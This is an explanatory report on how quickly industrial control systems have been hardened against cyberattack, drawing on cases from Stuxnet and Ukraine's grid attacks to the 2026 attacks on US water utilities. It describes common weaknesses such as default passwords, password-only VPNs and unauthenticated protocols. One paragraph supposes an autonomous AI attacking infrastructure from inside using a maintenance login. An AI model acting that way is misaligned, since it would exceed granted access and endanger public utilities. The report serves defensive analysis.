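# How fast industrial control systems and critical infrastructure have been hardened against cyberattack

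## What industrial control systems are and what hardening them involves

Industrial control systems (ICS) are the computers and devices that run a physical process such as a power station, a pipeline or a waterworks. They make up a large part of operational technology (OT), which covers all equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, including the heating and door locks of an office block. Information technology (IT) is ordinary office computing, which processes data.

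Plants long ran their control systems in isolation, on special-purpose hardware. Owners later adopted standard parts, which cost less, and connected the systems to company networks and the internet, which saved trips by allowing remote control. Much of the equipment that attackers can now reach was therefore designed by people who did not expect attacks. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 after it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, showed the danger, and security agencies and manufacturers have published warnings and fixes ever since. Hardening means any change that makes a system harder to break into or misuse. Existing records partly show how fast operators have done this, and their speed bears on how well they could withstand an attacker with capable AI.

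### From the water tank to the office

A water utility might pump water up to a tank on a hill, where a sensor measures the water level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer beside the pump, reads the sensor, starts the pump when the level falls below 3 metres, and stops it at 5. These two levels, stored in the controller's memory, are called set points, and the circle from sensor to controller to pump and back is called a control loop. Control loops run continuously, with cycles lasting from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

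The cabinet door holds a human-machine interface (HMI), the screen through which an operator watches and controls the process. The station is one of forty and has no staff, so on most days nobody looks at the screen. In the utility's control centre, supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software oversees all forty controllers. It requests readings from each station at fixed intervals, perhaps every 5 or every 60 seconds, over radio, telephone line, fibre or satellite, and it can send back new set points. A database called a historian stores the readings, and engineers reprogram the PLCs from a workstation. Beyond these systems is the office network, where people answer e-mail, send bills and write reports from the historian's data.

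Plant engineers sort these parts into the Purdue levels, the standard layering of plant networks, which Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) describe in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*. The sensor and the pump are Level 0, the PLC is Level 1, and the HMI and the SCADA software are Level 2. Systems that serve the whole site, such as the historian and the engineering workstation, are Level 3, and the office and company networks are Levels 4 and 5. NIST advises that firewalls allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a machine on Level 4 cannot connect directly to one on Level 2, 1 or 0. An attacker who starts with a stolen password in the billing office then has to get through several layers to reach the pump. If a PLC has its own modem and a public internet address, an attacker can bypass those layers and connect to it directly. The Purdue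 model did not allow for this because it assumed that plants had an air gap, meaning no link to outside networks, as Barbieri, Conti and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing the Use of Insecure ICS Protocols via IXP Network Traffic Analysis*.

### Why a plant cannot copy the office

Office computers last three to five years. NIST puts the lifetime of operational technology (OT) at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, and *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other federal bodies, describes life cycles of decades. A controller installed in 2010, the year Stuxnet was discovered, may well still be running a pump today.

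An office administrator can update and restart every machine overnight, but a utility has to plan an outage days or weeks ahead to restart the pump that fills a town's only tank. Both the vendor and the utility also have to test the update first. An ordinary network scan for weaknesses can knock an old device offline. Many controllers lack the memory for encryption, and some don't support passwords. Often only one vendor can service the system, and an owner who installs another firm's security software without that vendor's approval can lose support.

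Safety comes before everything else in industrial control systems. NIST rules out any security measure that impairs safety, which excludes some common office security practices. For example, locking a screen after three wrong passwords is sensible in a billing department but could keep a pumping station operator from stopping an overflow.

The most awkward difference is in the protocols, the fixed formats in which devices exchange readings and commands. Modbus, one of the most widespread, lets one machine read and write another's memory and has no authentication, meaning it doesn't check who is sending. Anyone who can reach the PLC over the network can change the upper set point from 5 metres to 9. Engineers call such devices insecure by design, and an ordinary patch doesn't help because they are working as their makers intended. According to CISA, most OT networks run without authentication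 or encryption. Barbieri and colleagues saw the same in live traffic. They sampled packets for 31 days in early 2020 at an internet exchange in north-east Italy, identified 168 industrial endpoints, and found that 75.6% of the ICS hosts used unencrypted communication without protection against tampering. The sample is small and regional, and covers only plants that send such traffic across the internet.

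MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes CISA as saying that secure versions of industrial protocols have been available for over two decades. CISA interviewed owners and operators to find out why so few use them. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), a notice to water utilities, lists the reasons as cost, complexity and operational risk, rather than the technology itself.

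### Six kinds of hardening

The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists five weaknesses that attackers use to cause incidents: insecure remote access, weak authentication, flawed or outdated software, poor separation between networks, and insecure protocols. Five kinds of hardening address these weaknesses, and a sixth limits the damage when the others fail. The six appear here roughly in order of effort, though the order will vary somewhat between plants.

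Taking devices off the internet is usually the cheapest hardening measure. It is the first one listed in CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), a fact sheet that the agency wrote with the FBI, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy. Search engines for connected equipment show which addresses have open ports, so an attacker can find exposed devices with little more than a browser. Rodda and Mavroudis used one of these engines, Shodan, and counted 68,243 OT devices, some of them decoys that researchers had set up to study attackers. At the pumping station, taking the equipment offline might only require unplugging a modem that a contractor left behind.

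Finding the modem is the harder part, because the utility first needs a complete list of its public addresses. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in six other countries, warns that compiling this list is difficult for organisations with several internet providers or infrastructure teams. Where a remote site needs a connection, EPA (2024) recommends compensating controls such as firewalls, central logging and a stronger login. Disconnecting the modem stops attackers who pick targets from a search engine, but not those who come in through the office network or use an infected USB stick, and the controller itself remains as vulnerable as before.

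The next step is to change weak passwords and add multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a hardware key. CISA reports that the systems attackers had recently targeted used factory passwords or ones that freely available tools could guess. Changing a password takes minutes, but an operator with forty stations has to change it at each one and tell every shift. Old controllers often cannot handle a second factor, so CISA suggests requiring it at least at the jump host, a hardened computer through which all remote users must pass. This keeps out people who guess or steal passwords, but not those who exploit a software flaw to bypass the login or use Modbus, which requires no login.

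Patching closes known vulnerabilities, which are listed in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Rodda and Mavroudis explain that an attacker can then no longer reuse a known attack and must develop a new one, which takes more time and skill. For the pumping station's PLC, the manufacturer writes and tests the patch, and the utility tries it on a spare controller, if it owns one. Engineers, operators, and safety and maintenance staff review the change. The patch is installed during an outage, and the whole system is backed up before and after. CISA discourages patching outside such windows unless the risk of an attack is unusually high. According to EPA, most water systems do not patch their control equipment regularly. Vendors may also have stopped issuing patches for older parts. A fully patched controller is still vulnerable to unpublished flaws, and if it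 is insecure by design, it is open to anyone who can send it a command.

Segmentation means dividing networks so that someone who breaks into the office side cannot reach the controllers. Our utility would put a firewall between the billing office and the control room, with a buffer network in the middle (a "demilitarised zone") that holds a copy of the historian. Office staff can then read pump data without connecting to the control room's network. A data diode is a stricter device whose hardware lets data travel only outwards. Most of the labour goes into working out which machines need to talk to each other, because the process can halt if the new rules block a connection that someone forgot.

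The main advantage of segmentation is that it protects equipment the owner cannot patch. But Rodda and Mavroudis call such a perimeter a single point of failure, with defenceless devices behind it. Perimeters fail in ordinary ways. CISA mentions bridged air gaps, misconfigured virtual networks, overly generous access rules, removable media, and logins that work on both the office and plant sides. The NCSC accepts segmentation for obsolete products only as a temporary measure and expects the owner to set a timeline for replacing them.

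Replacing controllers is the only full remedy for equipment that is insecure by design, but it is expensive. An office computer cannot take a controller's place, because a controller has to survive heat and dust, respond within a predictable time and connect to industrial sensors. The old program must also be moved to the new controller and tested to prove that the pump still stops at 5 metres. Owners who cannot afford this may "wrap" the old traffic instead, placing a gateway at each end of a connection to authenticate and protect the messages between them. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* notes that traffic beyond the gateways stays unprotected. Even a new controller may not solve the problem, because owners often leave its secure features off so that it will work with older equipment. WaterISAC expects the industry to be mitigating these old protocols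 for decades.

Manual operation means running a plant by hand when staff cannot use or trust its control computers. It does not keep attackers out, but it can keep a town supplied with water while somebody rebuilds the software. A crew drives to the pumping station, turns the pump switch from automatic to hand and reads the water level off a gauge. Writing the procedure takes little work, but staff lose the ability to follow it unless they practise, and CISA asks operators to test their manual controls, backups and standby systems routinely. Running forty stations by hand takes more crews than most utilities employ. Some processes also move too fast for people to control, which is why engineers automated them.

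### Measuring the speed

The window of exposure is the time from the discovery of a weakness until the owner closes it on the machine in service. The last few words matter, since a patch on the manufacturer's website protects no pump. For a large group of machines a second measure is more convenient: the exposure half-life, *h*, the time in which owners secure half of a group of exposed or unpatched devices. If S0 devices are open at the start, the number still open after time *t* is

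S(t) = S0 · 2^(−t/h)

If 1,000 controllers share a flaw and the half-life is one year, 500 remain unfixed after one year, 250 after two and 125 after three, and it takes about 6.6 years to get down to 10. This calculation assumes that owners fix the same share of the remaining controllers in every period. In practice, more careful owners fix theirs first, so a half-life estimated from the early months will tend to overstate how quickly the rest are fixed. Estimating the half-life from repeated internet scans has a further problem, because a device can disappear from a scan without having been secured.

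By the same arithmetic, a faster attacker would find more controllers open. If an attacker needs 26 weeks to turn the published flaw into a working attack, 707 of the 1,000 controllers are still open by then. If AI cuts the work to one week, 987 are. The number still open depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so to get back to 707, owners would have to cut their half-life from 52 weeks to two.

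Where hardening is very slow, the attacker's speed hardly matters. With a half-life of five years, 997 of 1,000 vulnerable controllers are still open after one week and 933 after 26 weeks, so a slow attacker finds almost as many targets as a fast one. AI would increase the risk there mainly by adding attackers who previously lacked the skill or patience to attack a pumping station.

A "capable AI adversary" can mean people, such as criminals or a state's hackers, who attack with strong AI tools, or an AI system that attacks on its own, for ends that no person gave it. People with AI tools will mostly start from outside the network, and fear of arrest or retaliation will hold some of them back. An AI acting on its own might start inside, if the utility had given it a login to help with maintenance or programming. Taking devices off the internet would then achieve little. Narrow permissions,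 network segmentation and a crew that can run the pumps by hand would matter more. In both cases, defence depends on work that plant staff have to plan, pay for and fit into an outage. If AI speeds up the attacker's work, is there evidence that defenders can speed up theirs?

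## Case histories: plants, power grids and pipelines

After an attack, investigators work out which weakness the attackers used and how long it had been open. This only partly shows how fast systems are hardened, because owners seldom publish what they changed and when. It is easier to find out whether the same weakness was used again, since attackers tend to go back to what worked.

### Controllers that obey anyone

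The Iranian plant that Stuxnet damaged had no internet connection, so the worm travelled on USB sticks and local networks until it reached the Siemens PLCs that set the centrifuges' speed. It changed the speeds while sending normal readings to the control room. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges.

Stuxnet exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not patched. Microsoft patched the first on 2 August 2010, about six weeks after a Belarusian antivirus firm found the worm, and the last in December. Siemens's control software contained a fixed password that someone had posted on a web forum in 2008, and Siemens advised customers against changing it because doing so might stop their plants. The PLCs also ran any program that came from an engineering workstation without checking who had sent it, and Siemens had no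 quick patch for this.

Fifteen years later, some PLCs still accepted commands without checking who sent them. In December 2025 an attacker inside a Polish heat and power plant connected to three Siemens PLCs. Staff told investigators that the PLCs went into stop mode and that a new password locked everyone else out, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. One of the three was an S7-300, from the same product line as one of Stuxnet's targets. The other two were newer models that owners can protect with a password, but the plant had probably not set one.

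Triton, malware that investigators found in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted safety controllers, which work separately from the ordinary PLCs and shut a plant down when pressure or temperature leaves the safe range. The plant's safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, had a physical key switch. Staff had left the key in the position that allows reprogramming, against the manufacturer's advice, so the attackers could load their own code over the network. The attackers also used an unpublished flaw in the controllers' built-in software. In August their code caused a fault, the controllers shut the plant down, and the owner called in investigators. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, later said that the controllers had already shut the plant down once in June and that staff had blamed a mechanical failure.

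Operators could turn the key immediately, but they had to wait for a software fix. According to the FBI, Schneider released one in June 2018, ten months after the shutdown. In March 2022 the bureau warned that older versions were still in use and open to a similar attack. No second attack of this kind on a safety system has come to light. However, US prosecutors have charged an employee of a Russian state institute with the Saudi attack and with a failed attempt in 2018 on a company that owned similar refineries in the United States. The indictment dates from June 2021 and was unsealed in March 2022.

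### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

Ukraine's power grid has suffered the longest series of cyberattacks of any country's. On 23 December 2015 attackers cut off about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies within half an hour. They did not need to exploit a software flaw, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the SANS Institute, a security training body. Office workers received documents that asked them to switch on macros, small programs inside a document. The attackers collected passwords from the infected computers and used them to enter the control network through a VPN, an encrypted remote connection, which apparently did not require a second proof of identity. They then opened the circuit breakers from the operators' screens.

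Macro viruses date from the 1990s, and multi-factor login was ordinary office security by 2015. ICS-CERT, the US government's control-systems team, had been issuing alerts about the malware family in those e-mails since 2014, along with a signature for detecting it. The intruders had been inside for more than six months, and nobody seems to have been watching the control network for unusual activity.

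Manual operation kept the blackout short. The attackers had erased computers in the control rooms and disabled the converters that carried commands to the substations, so the companies could not simply reverse the attack. Staff closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours, at most six according to SecurityWeek. E-ISAC rated the attack's effect on the national power system as low because the blackout was short and reached only a very small share of Ukraine's consumers. Repairing the control systems took far longer. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), which draws on a US team's interviews with staff, reports that all three companies were still running under constraints more than two months later.

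The advice after Ukraine's 2015 blackout was simple, with a second login factor near the top. Within a year, attackers had caused another blackout. Slowik (2018), in *Anatomy of an attack*, worked out from logs and recovered files that they may have begun their e-mail campaign in January 2016, a few weeks after the first blackout, and were in the office network of Ukrenergo, the national transmission operator, by October at the latest. They moved into the control network with genuine usernames and passwords, much as in 2015, and tried a single administrator password on more than 100 machines. The servers they used as a base ran Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in July 2015. Slowik thought even a junior security tester would have recognised the methods.

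The attackers' malware, which researchers call Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE, was new in that it opened the breakers by itself, sending commands in the grid's ordinary protocols. A substation lost power at 23:53 on 17 December. About a fifth of Kyiv's citizens were left without electricity, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024). Ukrenergo switched to manual operation and began restoring supply within 30 minutes, according to Slowik's (2018) slides for the same work.

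The attackers also had a tool for attacking protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before a fault destroys it. The tool exploited a vulnerability that Siemens had disclosed, along with a fix, in July 2015, 17 months before the attack. After re-examining the incident, the industrial security firm Dragos concluded that the blackout was only a first step, and that the attackers hoped to cause physical damage when staff restored power to an unprotected substation. That second step failed because of how the attackers carried it out, and Dragos does not credit any defence with stopping it.

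### Ukraine, 2022

Intruders were inside the network of a Ukrainian regional power company by 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's invasion. Over at least 51 days, they crossed from the office network to the control network and gathered the addresses and settings of eight high-voltage substations. On 8 April they set a new version of the Industroyer malware to run at 5:10 p.m., alongside programs that would erase the company's computers. A successful attack could have cut power to more than two million people, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2023).

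The attack failed because staff noticed it and stopped it together with Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, and the Slovak security firm ESET. Based on public reports, the laboratory thinks staff probably understood what was happening just before the malware sent its commands. The substations would probably have carried out those commands, since the attackers had reused the part of the 2016 malware that opens breakers, and the protocol was still vulnerable to it more than five years after that code first caused a blackout.

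How the defenders stopped the attack remains mostly secret. Victor Zhora, a senior official at Ukraine's cybersecurity agency, acknowledged extensive foreign help and the disruption of one component of the control system, but would not explain how the defense worked, according to WHDH's *Ukraine says potent Russian hack against power grid thwarted*. The defense may not have been a complete success. CyberScoop reports that, according to an earlier CERT-UA document, nine stations were temporarily switched off. Zhora called that document preliminary, and the agency then said it knew of only one substation.

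Six months later an attack did cut the power. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes the British-funded investigation by the security firm Mandiant. Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, had been inside the operator's systems since June 2022 or earlier and may have had access to the SCADA system for up to three months. On 10 October it used a built-in function of the SCADA software to send commands, probably to open breakers. The outage came as missiles began to fall on several cities, including the operator's. The size and length of the outage are not public.

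The manufacturer has shipped the software with that function switched off since 2014, but the operator was running an older, unsupported version. A safer version had been on the market for eight years, so the window of exposure was at least that long.

### How much of the improvement was hardening?

Ukraine is the best recorded example of a defender improving under repeated attack. Comparing the four attacks shows where it improved.

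| Attack | Time inside beforehand | Power lost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015, three distribution companies | more than 6 months | about 225,000 customers | within hours, by hand |
| December 2016, Ukrenergo | at least 6 weeks, perhaps 11 months | about a fifth of Kyiv | began within 30 minutes, by hand |
| April 2022, a regional company | at least 51 days | none, by the government's account | none needed |
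| October 2022, an unnamed operator | more than 3 months | an outage of unpublished size | unpublished |

Recovery got faster, and in April 2022 the defenders stopped the attack at the last moment. But these reports contain no evidence that defenders got better at keeping intruders out. Each time, the attackers got from the office network into the control system and had weeks or months to look around. Idaho National Laboratory listed 224 traces that the April 2022 intruders would have left before the final step, and judged that staff had a fair chance of noticing 122 of them.

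Warning accounts for much of the difference. ESET had analysed the first Industroyer in 2017, so it recognised the related malware in April 2022, and Ukraine was at war and expecting attacks. Ukraine had foreign help from the beginning. A US team travelled there after the 2015 blackout, and foreign specialists took part in both responses in 2022. The skill of the staff came even earlier. E-ISAC already called the Ukrainian response impressive in 2016, before anyone had had time to harden much.

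The attackers also changed, which complicates the comparison. Proska and colleagues observe that the Russian operations of 2022 had fewer destructive steps than those of 2015 and 2016, and attribute this to the pace of a war. Operators recover sooner when their computers and converters still work, whether or not they have hardened anything.

Hardening may have done more than the record shows, since intrusions that get no further than business systems such as billing attract little coverage. But the October attack targeted software with an unsafe default from before 2014, which makes it hard to believe that the grid as a whole had closed its old weaknesses in the almost seven years since the first blackout. The campaign also continued. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Russia’s Sandworm APT targets critical infrastructure in Ukraine*, CERT-UA uncovered intrusions that had begun in early 2024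 and targeted nearly twenty energy, water and heating suppliers in ten regions.

Defences that depend on noticing an intruder in time are vulnerable if AI speeds up attacks. Proska and colleagues estimate that Sandworm may have needed as little as two months to develop the control-system part of its October attack. If AI tools cut such work from seven weeks to one, staff at the company attacked in April would have had a seventh of the time to spot anything, with the same people and alarms.

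### Remote logins in the United States

American operators could read about the Ukrainian VPN in the spring of 2016, but five years later a similar gap led to the loss of much of the US east coast's petrol supply. On 7 May 2021 a criminal group locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used in the region. Joseph Blount, then the chief executive, told a Senate committee a month later that the intruders had probably come in through an old VPN account that the company had not meant to keep in use. The account required only a password, though a complicated one.

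Colonial, not the attackers, shut down the pipeline. Blount testified that an employee found the ransom note shortly before 5 a.m., and that by 6:10 the company had halted all 5,500 miles of pipe to keep the intruders from getting any further. Colonial had no evidence then that they had reached the control systems, but it could not rule it out. A company sure that its office network was separated from its pump controls might have kept at least part of the pipeline running. Colonial ran one line manually while supplies lasted, paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and restarted the system on 12 May.

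By the June hearing, the pipeline's owner had closed the old account and added protections to its remote logins. This is one of the few repairs in these cases with a recorded date, and it took a month at most. The owner had money and the attention of Congress, and the weakness was in office equipment, which can be fixed without scheduling an outage. The federal government then issued security directives for other pipelines.

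Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, caused no shutdown, so nothing forced anyone to look for it. In February 2024 CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency reported that it had kept access to the office networks of some American infrastructure operators for at least five years. It got in through flaws in routers, firewalls and VPN equipment, many of them known and with patches available, and then used stolen passwords and the administrators' own tools. The agencies believe that it was preparing to disrupt the equipment behind those networks in a crisis. They infer this from what the group looked at, and its choice of victims, which had little worth spying on, supports the inference. Dragos estimates that the group had access to a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days, and the utility learned of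 the intrusion when the FBI called.

Old equipment can quickly become vulnerable again after it is cleaned. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court order, deleted the group's malware from hundreds of small-office routers that it used to hide its traffic. Restarting a router undid the FBI's protection, and most of the models no longer received updates from their makers, so the only lasting fix was to replace them. In late 2024 the security firm SecurityScorecard reported that the group was rebuilding its network on old routers.

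### Poland, December 2025

In Poland on 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers, a manufacturer, and a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. They exploited remote access protected only by passwords and equipment that doesn't verify who is connecting to it.

The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, found that the firewall at every farm had an internet-facing VPN login that required only a password. Some of these firewalls had also had known vulnerabilities for long periods, and using one password at many sites is common in the industry. The attackers then found factory passwords on the controllers that link a farm to the grid operator, on some protective relays and on the converters beside them. They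 ruined much of this equipment, and the operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating power. CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

The manufacturers had already offered remedies for part of this. Hitachi Energy had added a check that lets a controller refuse altered software, but owners had to switch it on, and none of the owners with a suitable version had done so. The check also had a flaw, which a later version fixed. The relays would no longer have had their default account if the installers had followed the instructions.

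A small amount of hardening protected equipment at some of the same sites. Where the operator's computer had a different password, the attackers tried to guess it, failed, and left the machine undamaged. At the smaller heat plant the firewall withstood their login attempts twice, three days apart. These comparisons are rough because the sites differed in other ways, but the attacker and the month were the same.

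The large heat plant held out because detection software on its computers stopped a data-erasing program on more than 100 machines on the day of the attack, and blocked a slightly altered copy later that day. Suspicious activity had begun there in March 2025, and the intruders had stolen administrators' passwords. AI seems to have played a small part in the attack on the manufacturer, where a language model probably wrote one function of the erasing program. The function was meant to save time but made the program slower.

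The smaller heat plant had changed its firewall password, but the attackers got in from a wind farm through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with remote equipment. Any device on that network could connect to any other, and a controller at the heat plant still had its factory password. After exploring for a week, the attackers stopped the steam turbine and the water treatment system at about 7 a.m. Staff began resetting the PLCs and reloading saved programs around 7:30, while the intruders were still in the network. No customer lost heat or power. The backups let staff recover, as closing breakers by hand had in Ukraine.

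Nobody at the plant suspected an attack. Management assumed that contractors working on site had made a mistake, and it reported the event for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other incidents. The analysis took more than three months, and the team published it on 8 August 2026, over seven months after the attack. Until then, operators elsewhere had no public description of the route through the mobile network, although CERT Polska's surveys found that the same open arrangement is common in Poland, and the team believes it is widespread abroad.

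Advice on the simpler weaknesses came sooner. CERT Polska published its first report 32 days after the attack, and the US authorities then urged operators to change default passwords immediately and require their suppliers to do the same, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland energy sector cyber incident highlights OT and ICS security gaps*. There is no public count of how many operators did so.

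### A British plant, and the cases nobody publishes

A British power plant went offline for four days in July 2026, and the outage became public in late August. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, relays a *Telegraph* report, based on unnamed sources, that Iranian hackers were responsible. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, confirmed only that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" and that the government had briefed the heads of energy companies afterwards. The national electricity supply was not affected.

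The weakness the attackers used is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how long it had been known or whether it remains unfixed elsewhere. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* that even the type of plant is unknown. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same group was behind attacks on American water utilities that summer. James Griffiths, a former adviser at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, thought four days could be a quick recovery, depending on how much damage the attackers had done.

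E-ISAC noted in 2016 that victims very rarely release their internal logs, and considered the Ukrainian companies unusually open. Even so, the ICS-CERT alert contains just one sentence about three other Ukrainian organisations that the same campaign entered without disrupting their work. These cases would have been the most useful for judging hardening, because something prevented damage, perhaps a good barrier or perhaps the attackers' lack of interest.

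The owners in these histories are also not a representative sample of the industry. Attackers picked some because a state wanted to hurt their country, and others, such as Colonial, because a password happened to work. Owners targeted by states may have been better defended than the average utility and still been breached, while those like Colonial may have been worse defended. Fifteen years of such cases show that attackers kept finding password-only VPNs, but not what share of utilities still allow them.

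Much of the evidence also disappears. In Poland the attackers wiped the logs by resetting the firewalls, and staff at the smaller heat plant erased more evidence when they restored the PLCs. Investigators never learned how the intruders first entered the Ukrainian companies in either of the 2022 attacks. Operators can also mistake an attack for an ordinary fault, as they did at first at the Saudi and Polish plants. They often make the opposite mistake and blame malware for breakdowns it did not cause, which is why the SANS analysts at first doubted the Ukrainian reports of 2015.

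In these cases, the start of the window of exposure is known, but the end nearly always isn't. The unsafe function in the Ukrainian SCADA software had been avoidable for eight years when Sandworm used it, and some of Schneider's safety controllers were still open to a Triton-like attack almost four years after the fix. Both figures are minimums, and no one has published when the last of those machines was secured, or whether it has been.

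## Case histories: water systems

Since at least 2023, attackers have entered American water utilities through controllers and operator screens that are reachable from the internet and have a factory password, a weak password or none. Utilities can usually fix this without a patch. Because federal agencies have warned about it, the water sector is a rough test of what happens to a known weakness after repeated warnings.

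### Oldsmar, 2021

On 5 February 2021 an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the cursor move on his screen. The set point for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that utilities add in small doses to make water less acidic, went from 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator changed it back at once. Three days later the county sheriff said a hacker had tried to poison the town's water. Officials soon added that the plant's computers shared one password for remote access and apparently had no firewall between them and the internet. On 11 February the FBI, CISA and the EPA told utilities nationwide to secure their remote logins.

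In 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, called the reported attack a non-event and said that the employee had probably changed the setting himself. The FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. Oldsmar is therefore poor evidence about attackers. But whoever changed the setting, the plant did use a shared password, and utilities had a national warning about weak remote logins almost three years before the next famous case.

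### Aliquippa and Muleshoe

In November 2023 a screen at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, displayed a message declaring all equipment made in Israel a legal target. It was connected to a PLC made by Unitronics, an Israeli manufacturer. The intruders called themselves CyberAv3ngers, a group that the US government ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. They needed no software flaw because the devices they hit were open to the internet and still had their default passwords, according to CISA's findings quoted in IT Brew's *An ‘alarming’ find from Censys*. The authority took the system offline and switched to manual operation. CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), an alert dated 28 November, reported no known risk to the town's water. Six weeks before the break-in, the EPA had withdrawn a requirement that states inspect the cybersecurity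 of water systems.

The same campaign compromised at least 75 devices, and the attackers replaced the owner's program with their own on some of them. In July 2026 the FBI and its partner agencies wrote that such code "continues to be observed to date". If these are the same devices, some owners have left a publicly known infection in place for more than two and a half years.

In January 2024, about seven weeks after CISA's alert, intruders broke into a remote login system in Muleshoe, Texas, and made a water tank overflow until staff switched to manual operation. A Russian group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn claimed the attack and posted a video of it. The group and the equipment differed from the previous case, but the intruders again got in through a login open to the internet.

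In December 2024, almost a year later, EPA and CISA (2024) warned that they still often found water systems' human-machine interfaces using only public search tools. In summer 2024, the scanning company Censys had found 94 of them, half of which let anyone operate the controls without logging in.

### 110 days

The United States and Iran have been at war since 28 February 2026. On 7 April six federal bodies issued a joint advisory (AA26-097A), the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). They warned that a group linked to Iran had been disrupting PLCs at water, energy and local government sites since at least March, in a few cases with financial loss. The intruders rented servers abroad, installed Rockwell Automation's programming software for its PLCs, and connected to exposed controllers as a visiting engineer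 would. They copied the project file, which holds a controller's program and settings, and falsified the readings on operators' screens. The FBI traced some of the rented addresses back to January 2025, fifteen months before the warning.

The first piece of advice was to take PLCs off the public internet. Owners of controllers with a physical mode switch were also advised to set it to "run", which blocks remote reprogramming. In 2017, the Triton attackers were able to get into the Saudi safety controllers because a similar switch had been left in the wrong position.

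On 22 July the agencies updated the advisory to report that the group had also targeted Schneider Electric and Siemens controllers. At one victim, it had loaded a project file that kept the plant's ordinary logic but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Such changes, more serious than the slogans of 2023, had disabled shutdowns and alarms, so equipment could enter a dangerous state without anyone being alerted.

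The Minnesota attacks began four days later, on 26 July, 110 days after the original advisory. Over two days they disrupted water and wastewater operations in more than 30 communities. In Braham, a town of about 1,700, a pump at the treatment plant stopped, and the city asked residents to save water while it drew on a storage tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and had the water flowing again in a couple of hours, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (McLaughlin, 2026). Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, disconnected the cellular-linked equipment at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, and crews ran the system by hand. Maple Plain declared a local state of emergency.

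The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice of 30 July, describes attacks on utilities in at least seven states. The attackers reached two Rockwell models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, over the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords, so the owners could no longer monitor their equipment and sometimes could not control it. As part of this, the attackers switched on password protection and then set a password, which suggests that some owners had never used the feature.

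Neither MicroLogix model was on the agencies' April list of targeted devices, which were the CompactLogix and the Micro850. An owner who only checked the list for their model could have decided that the warning didn't apply to them, even though the agencies had asked everyone with an exposed PLC to disconnect it.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Minnesota state officials had not identified the type of controller, the attackers' way in or the flaw they exploited, and that the federal agencies had not linked their notice to the Minnesota attacks. The timing, the lockouts and Plymouth's decision to pull its cellular equipment suggest that the attackers used the same route there, but nobody has published proof.

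### How much harm

By early August the attacks had reached at least a dozen states, according to sources cited in CBS News's *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. Michigan confirmed nine affected water systems. The largest known effect was in Georgia, where pressure fell at the Clayton County Water Authority, near Atlanta, and the authority told its 300,000 customers to boil their water, according to the security company Tenable's running summary, *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*. Service was back within hours. In late August CISA counted more than 100 exposed water and wastewater systems that attackers had targeted during July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Targeted systems were not necessarily disrupted, so the number of utilities that lost control of anything is probably smaller.

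Physical harm stayed limited. Minnesota officials said drinking water was unaffected. Utilities elsewhere reported some flooding and a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. CISA (2026) mentions boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". The harm to each utility depended partly on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual control.

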